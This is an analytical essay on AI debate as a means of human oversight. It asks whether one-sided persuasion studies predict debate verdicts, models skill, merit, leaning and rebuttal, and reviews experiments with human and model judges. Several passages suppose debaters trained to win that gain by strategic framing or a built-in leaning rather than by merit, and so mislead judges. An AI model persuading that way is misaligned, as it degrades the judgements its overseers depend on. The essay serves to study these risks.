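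Reasons made even less difference on the bridge version of the trolley problem. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 70% of people approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT recommended it with an argument, and 77% approved after it gave the recommendation alone. But the argument was short, and even without it, most people can probably think of the case for saving five lives.

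A debater could gain some advantage by making its argument more emotional, even if the substance stays the same. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used language models to rewrite arguments in English and German to be more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. In more than half of cases, this did not change how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt.

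Models that act as judges also respond to content, at least in a crude way. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that supplying more arguments had no consistent effect, but that one-sided arguments changed models' answers less often when they were about a different question. This shows that models distinguish relevant arguments from irrelevant ones, which is much easier than distinguishing a good argument from a plausible bad one. The experiments on people have the same gap, because they compare sensible reasons with nonsense or with no reasons, whereas two capable debaters would both offer sensible reasons.

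### Popular arguments and good arguments

An argument can be of a widely accepted kind and still be bad. For example, a false claim that a vaccine injures children is an argument about harm, so it counts towards an argument advantage as much as a true claim would.

Conservatives have a deeper objection. Suppose a town wants to build flats on an old war cemetery. Harm and fairness favour the flats, because people need homes and the dead cannot suffer. Opponents appeal to loyalty and the sanctity of graves. Calling the flats better supported because liberals don't respond to loyalty or sanctity assumes that liberals are right to ignore those values, which is part of the disagreement.

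Public approval is a doubtful guide to moral reasoning. In one study, people rated a model's moral advice above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. A critic named Marcus later told Scientific American that it seemed "wrongheaded" to treat the average judgement of crowd workers as more reliable than Appiah's.

The best reply is that a decision binding on people with different moral outlooks should rest, as far as possible, on reasons they all recognise. Argument advantage roughly measures how well such reasons support a position, and the falling support for immigrants' rights shows that it doesn't simply measure popularity. This suggests that a verdict based on argument advantage would be easier to justify to everyone, but it could still be wrong. In the cemetery case, the verdict would favour the flats even if the dead are owed something.

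Debaters can also learn which kinds of argument work. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study finding that people often use arguments about harm strategically when they debate women's bodily autonomy. Training a model to win debates would reward the same strategy. The model could defend the cemetery by describing the distress of bereaved families, and the flats would lose some of their advantage without any change in the merits of either side.

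## What happens when both sides argue before the same judge

In most of the experiments on people so far, one model argued one side, whereas the judge in an AI debate hears both. We can use these experiments to predict the results of debates only if we know how opposing cases combine. The simplest assumption is that their effects add up, with each case moving the judge towards its own side. This is probably too simple, but it shows what we can conclude from finding that both sides shift opinion by equal amounts.

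### Adding up two opposing cases

Suppose the judge rates a proposal from 0 to 100, and each case is the sum of three parts:

final view = starting view + case for − case against

case = skill + merit + leaning

Skill is how far the debater could move people toward any position. Merit is the extra persuasiveness that comes from arguing the better-supported side, and leaning is the extra persuasiveness that comes from arguing the side the debater already favours.

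In a debate between two copies of the same model, skill is equal on both sides and cancels:

change in the judge's view = difference in merit + difference in leaning

A model's leaning toward one side doesn't cancel when it debates a copy of itself, because only one copy argues for the side they both favour. If the debaters are different models with unequal skill, researchers can hold the debate twice, swapping sides, and average the results. For example, if one debater has a skill of 9, the other has a skill of 5, and the proposal has a merit advantage of 2, the judge's rating rises by 6 when the better debater argues for the proposal and falls by 2 when the other one does. The average is a rise of 2, which equals the merit advantage. Swapping sides would not remove a leaning that both models share.

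If the effects of the two cases do add up like this, one-sided experiments predict debates very well. The asymmetry they measure is the shift produced by the case for minus the shift produced by the case against, which is also how far a debate would move the judge. When each case alone moves people 8 points toward its side, a debate should leave the average judge's view unchanged. Merit could still have an effect, because several combinations of skill, merit and leaning add up to 8.

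### Three explanations for equal shifts

In these invented examples, both cases move people 8 points and the judge starts at 50. The three numbers in each sum are skill, merit and leaning.

| Situation | Case for | Case against | Final view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit has no effect on people | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 + 0 = 8 | 50 |
| The two sides are equally supported | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 50 |
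| Merit and leaning offset each other | 5 + 3 + 0 = 8 | 5 + 0 + 3 = 8 | 50 |

If merit has no effect on the judge's decision, even a far better supported case for the proposal would gain no advantage in debate, and the same would be true for any other question.

If the two sides are equally well supported, people do respond to merit but have no better side to move towards. Debate could still work well on other questions. For example, if merit added 5 points to one case and 1 to the other, the same debaters would move the judge from 50 to 54.

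When merit and leaning offset each other, the proposal has the better case but the model leans against it. A model with no leaning would move the judge to 53, and one that leaned equally towards the proposal would move the judge to 56. Repeating the experiment with models that lean different ways would reveal this situation. To tell the other two situations apart, researchers would need to test questions on which one side is clearly better supported by some standard other than persuasiveness.

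Equal average shifts across many issues are even less informative, because the effect of merit cancels out when it helps some proposals and hurts others, as in the earlier example of two policies. To detect that effect, researchers would have to score each shift as towards or away from the better-supported side, instead of for or against the proposal.

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues largely avoid this problem because nearly all the theories were false. Arguing against a theory therefore almost always meant arguing for the truth, so an average over theories could not have hidden a large advantage for the true side. In policy experiments, whether an argument is for or against a proposal doesn't indicate its merit in this way.

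### From points to verdicts

A debate usually ends with a verdict for one side, so a small advantage in points matters only if it changes who wins. Suppose judges' final ratings average 53, with a standard deviation of 20, and each judge votes for the proposal if their rating is above 50. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 56% of judges will vote for it. If the proposal is the better side, a single judge is barely more reliable than a coin toss, but a majority of 101 independent judges would choose correctly about 89% of the time. A training process that used thousands of verdicts could also pick up a 3-point advantage, and it would do so just as easily if the advantage came from a leaning toward one side rather than from the better case.

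The judges' starting view can matter more than either. Suppose judges start at an average of 60 and the better-supported side is against the proposal. If the merits of that side's case move the average 3 points its way, the share who vote for the proposal falls from about 69% to about 64%. The worse side still wins, even though the debate moved judges toward the better one. One remedy is to reward debaters for how far they move the judge, which some public debating events do by polling the audience before and after.

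### When people hear two opposing messages

Political scientists tested how opposing messages combine long before language models could argue. They studied framing, in which a message emphasises one consideration that bears on an issue. In 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out that most framing experiments had shown each person only one side's frame, whereas in politics people usually hear both. Their own survey experiments asked about government spending to help the poor and about whether to allow a rally by a group with extreme views. In the rally experiment, each respondent heard about the importance of free speech, the risk of violence, both or neither.

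Each frame on its own moved opinion towards its side. When people heard both, the effects largely cancelled out, and their answers matched their general political values more closely than after a single frame that opposed those values. This is consistent with the two effects simply adding together when the cases are equally strong. It also suggests that a balanced debate about values may mostly help judges work out which side they already leaned towards.

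Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that opposing frames do not always cancel out. They studied a proposal to limit urban growth and a rally by a hate group. One set of people rated how persuasive various frames were, and then other participants saw different combinations of strong and weak ones. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when participants saw the weak frame more than once, and a weak frame sometimes pushed people towards the opposite side.

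The frame that was more persuasive alone usually did better in competition too, which supports using one-sided persuasion to predict the results of a debate. The results are weaker evidence about which arguments have more merit. Chong and Druckman called a frame strong if people found it persuasive, and warned that strong frames need not be morally or intellectually better arguments. For example, a misleading appeal to fear can be a strong frame. The experiments also presented the two messages side by side, without either side replying to the other.

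### What rebuttal adds

In a debate, each side can also weaken the other's case. This requires two more terms:

final view = starting view + case for − case against + rebuttal of the case against − rebuttal of the case for

In the earlier example of a proposal to ban cars from a town centre, each case moves people 8 points when they hear it alone. The case against relies on a town where shops lost half their trade after a ban. The debater in favour replies that the town's largest employer closed in the same month, which takes 5 points off the case against. The debater against the ban finds only a small exaggeration to correct, which takes 1 point off the case in favour. That leaves 7 points in favour and 3 against, so the judge moves from 50 to 54, although the two cases were equally persuasive alone.

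A debater can rebut an argument without finding a factual error in it. If one side argues that a ban violates drivers' freedom to use the streets, the other can ask why the same freedom doesn't extend to people who want to walk there safely. A judge who finds this convincing will give the argument from freedom less weight.

Experiments with one advocate can't measure the effect of rebuttal, because their results depend only on participants' starting views and the separate case made for each side. If a model shifts opinion by 8 points in each direction, rebuttal could still favour the proposal by 4 points, favour its opponents by 4 points or make no difference. In the minimum-wage experiment by Chen and colleagues, no model had to defend its claims against an equally skilled opponent. Participants can raise objections themselves, but few know the research on minimum wages well enough to notice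 what a model has left out. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave people after misleading conversations are closer to rebuttal, but the first model had no chance to answer them.

Rebuttal does not necessarily help the better side. A debater can make a misleading objection in one sentence that takes its opponent a paragraph to answer, which is a serious problem when each turn has a word limit. Rebuttal helps the better side only if bad arguments are easier to damage than good ones. This assumption extends the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one to arguments that contain no lies.

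Comparing debate with a single adviser doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttal either, because a debate adds both a second case and replies to the first. In their experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues instructed each debater to point out flaws in its opponent's reasoning, answer criticisms of its own, and not concede. Judges therefore received the second case and the rebuttals in the same text.

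The format of the single adviser also matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which covers problems in code, logic and mathematics, an adviser in the full format produced false agreement much more often than a debate did. An adviser that gave only an opening statement, with no rebuttals, produced less of it. A long session with one adviser may therefore be unusually misleading, and some of debate's apparent benefit in other studies could come from comparing it with that format.

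### Two models and a human judge

The early experiments on debate used reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could not, so they had to inform the judge about it. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time.

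Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers. Simply adding skill to each side's support would not explain this, because extra skill on both sides should cancel. Perhaps skill multiplies support instead. If the two sides' support is worth 4 and 3, debaters with a skill of 2 would produce cases worth 8 and 6, and debaters with a skill of 3 would produce cases worth 12 and 9, widening the gap from 2 points to 3. Skill could also narrow the gap, if a good debater can make a weak case sound almost as convincing as a strong one. On questions about a story, where one side can quote the relevant passage, skill seems to have widened the gap more than it narrowed it.

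Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested a more political subject, claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 Americans as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges rated claims true or false, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They then either questioned a single GPT-4o adviser, randomly assigned to argue that the claim was true or false, or watched two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides for three rounds. Judges could question either debater but could not look up the sources the debaters cited.

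Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy after hearing from a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The 10-point difference in final accuracy came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who reached 71.1% after debates and 55.9% after a single adviser. Sceptical judges reached 69.0% and 64.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Adding a second debater helped mainstream judges mainly by making them less likely to abandon a right answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions. According to the published percentages, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions in both formats, so debate did not correct more mistakes.

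One weakness of the comparison between formats is that judges in the debates were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 judges took part in the single-adviser sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Initial answers in the debates were only slightly more accurate, but careful people may gain more from hearing two sides.

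### A test of the inference on factual claims

The same study allows a rough test of the inference from equal one-sided shifts to debate, although Rahman and colleagues did not design it for that. They report results separately for sessions in which the adviser was right and sessions in which it was wrong. Combining their figures gives these averages:

| | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
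| Single adviser arguing the true side | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 points |
| Single adviser arguing the false side | 60.9% | 37.4% | −23.5 points |
| Debate between the two sides | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |

The two advisers moved people almost equally far when each argued alone, but on these numbers, debate gave the true side an advantage. If the advisers' separate effects had added up in percentage points, debate would have lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Instead, it raised accuracy by 6.9 points.

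There is some evidence that rebuttal explains the difference. Two AI raters agreed that about 67% of the debates relied on conflicting evidence, compared with 43% to 56% of the single-adviser sessions. Another possible explanation is that persuasion was measured in percentage-point shifts. More than 60% of judges began with the right answer, so an adviser arguing the false side had more people to win over. Among judges who initially disagreed with the adviser, 75% switched when it was right and 51% when it was wrong. The true side therefore had an advantage in one-sided persuasion too, but the percentage-point shifts did not show this.

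Odds account better than percentage points for accuracy having less room to rise than to fall. An adviser arguing the true side multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.2, from 1.63 to 5.23, while one arguing the false side divided them by about 2.6. If both effects apply in a debate, the odds should rise by a factor of 3.2 / 2.6, or about 1.23. Starting from 63.2%, that gives a final accuracy of about 68%, close to the actual 70.1%. On this scale, the one-sided results predict the debate result fairly well, leaving a gap of only about two percentage points that rebuttal might explain.

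These data aren't enough to choose between the two explanations. The 1.5-point gap between the single advisers has a standard error of at least 5 points, and probably more because each person judged several claims. Even the difference between the 6.9-point gain and the predicted fall is only about 1.4 standard errors. Also, no group judged the claims twice without hearing an argument, so some of the gain after debates could have come from reconsidering the claims. The calculation does show, however, that a study can easily find equal persuasion in percentage points even when one side has an advantage in debate.

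Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than this after debates, and considerably worse after hearing from one side, when they were often confident and wrong.

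Language models did at least as well as people when they judged the same kind of debate. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, and 78.5% when it played a judge with a particular background and beliefs and the debaters knew whom they were addressing. In the June 2025 version of the study, only language models judged claims about climate change, so that version has no evidence on how people respond to climate debates.

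Other experiments with model judges were less encouraging. Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems, and debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges often did as well or better when they saw only the proposed answers. Debate failed mainly when both debaters were wrong, because the judge tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible. Both debaters can't be wrong when they are assigned opposite sides of a true-or-false claim.

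### Why factual debates don't settle value questions

On the COVID-19 claims, the true side could cite better evidence. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters both reliable and misleading sources. The researchers found reliable sources easily but often had to search untrustworthy websites for the misleading ones. On a question such as whether a quieter town centre is worth some lost trade, both sides may find excellent evidence in reliable sources.

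When sceptical and mainstream judges disagreed about whether a claim was true, at least one group was mistaken, and accuracy showed which. On a policy or moral issue, two judges may reach different verdicts after the same debate without either being mistaken, for example because one cares more about liberty and the other about equality. If the debate brought their verdicts closer together, that would show that it had influenced them, but not that it had improved their judgement.

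Carro and colleagues held debates on subjective questions, which have no correct answers, so they could not calculate the judge's accuracy. Their win rates by prior belief do not measure how often the better side won.

The problem that Elasky and Nakasako found can also arise with value questions. If two sides debate whether to ban all cars from the town centre or allow them everywhere, neither might mention a ban only on Saturdays, which most residents might prefer. Two policies rarely cover every possibility, as "true" and "false" do for a factual claim, so a debate can have a winner even when both proposals are poor.

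### Where the inference holds and where it fails

The inference is most convincing for disputes that remain after both sides accept the same facts. In these disputes, neither debater can expose a false figure, and both can appeal to something the judge cares about. If the two cases are equally persuasive on their own, rebuttal can change little. Sniderman and Theriault's results suggest that the judge will then fall back on existing values, and the experiments on trolley problems suggest that advice can sway people even when it gives no good reasons. We could learn something about the judge from the verdict, but very little about which side was better.

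A supporter of debate could reply that few real disputes reach this point. People disagree about cars in the town centre partly because they believe different things about trade, air quality and what happened in other towns. A single model can exploit this by choosing its evidence, and a listener who hears only one side has little protection. Equal shifts in opinion after one-sided arguments may therefore show how easily people accept an unopposed case, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. The COVID-19 results fit this view, since false advisers were very persuasive alone but much less so against an opponent.

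The second argument is stronger for policy disputes with a large factual part, and the first is stronger for conflicts between basic values. Many disputes involve both, and a debate might then remove bad evidence from each side but give no guidance on the remaining choice between values. That would still be better than hearing one side, but it would not be a merit advantage on the value question.

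Even for pure value questions, equal average shifts in opinion are not enough to support the inference. The shifts must be equal on the particular question under debate, measured on a scale that accounts for where people started. The models' leanings must not be hiding a difference in merit between the two sides. Rebuttals must also be equally effective on both sides, which no experiment with a single advocate can establish.

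Researchers could check these conditions with a larger experiment that randomly assigns people to read no argument, the case for, the case against, both opening cases without replies, or a full debate. If the effects of the two cases add up, the group that reads both openings should have an average rating of F + A − C, where F, A and C are the average ratings from the groups that read the case for, the case against and no argument. The difference between the both-openings group and the full-debate group would measure the effect of rebuttal, provided the texts were of similar length. If each group's average had a standard error of 1 point, the estimate of rebuttal would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the test of whether the effects add up would have a standard error of 2 points.

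To find out whether rebuttal favours the better side, the experiment would also need questions with an independent measure of merit. The 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues took from deliberative polls could work. Researchers could then test whether judges who read the full debate moved further towards the side that had gained support in the polls than judges who read only the two openings.
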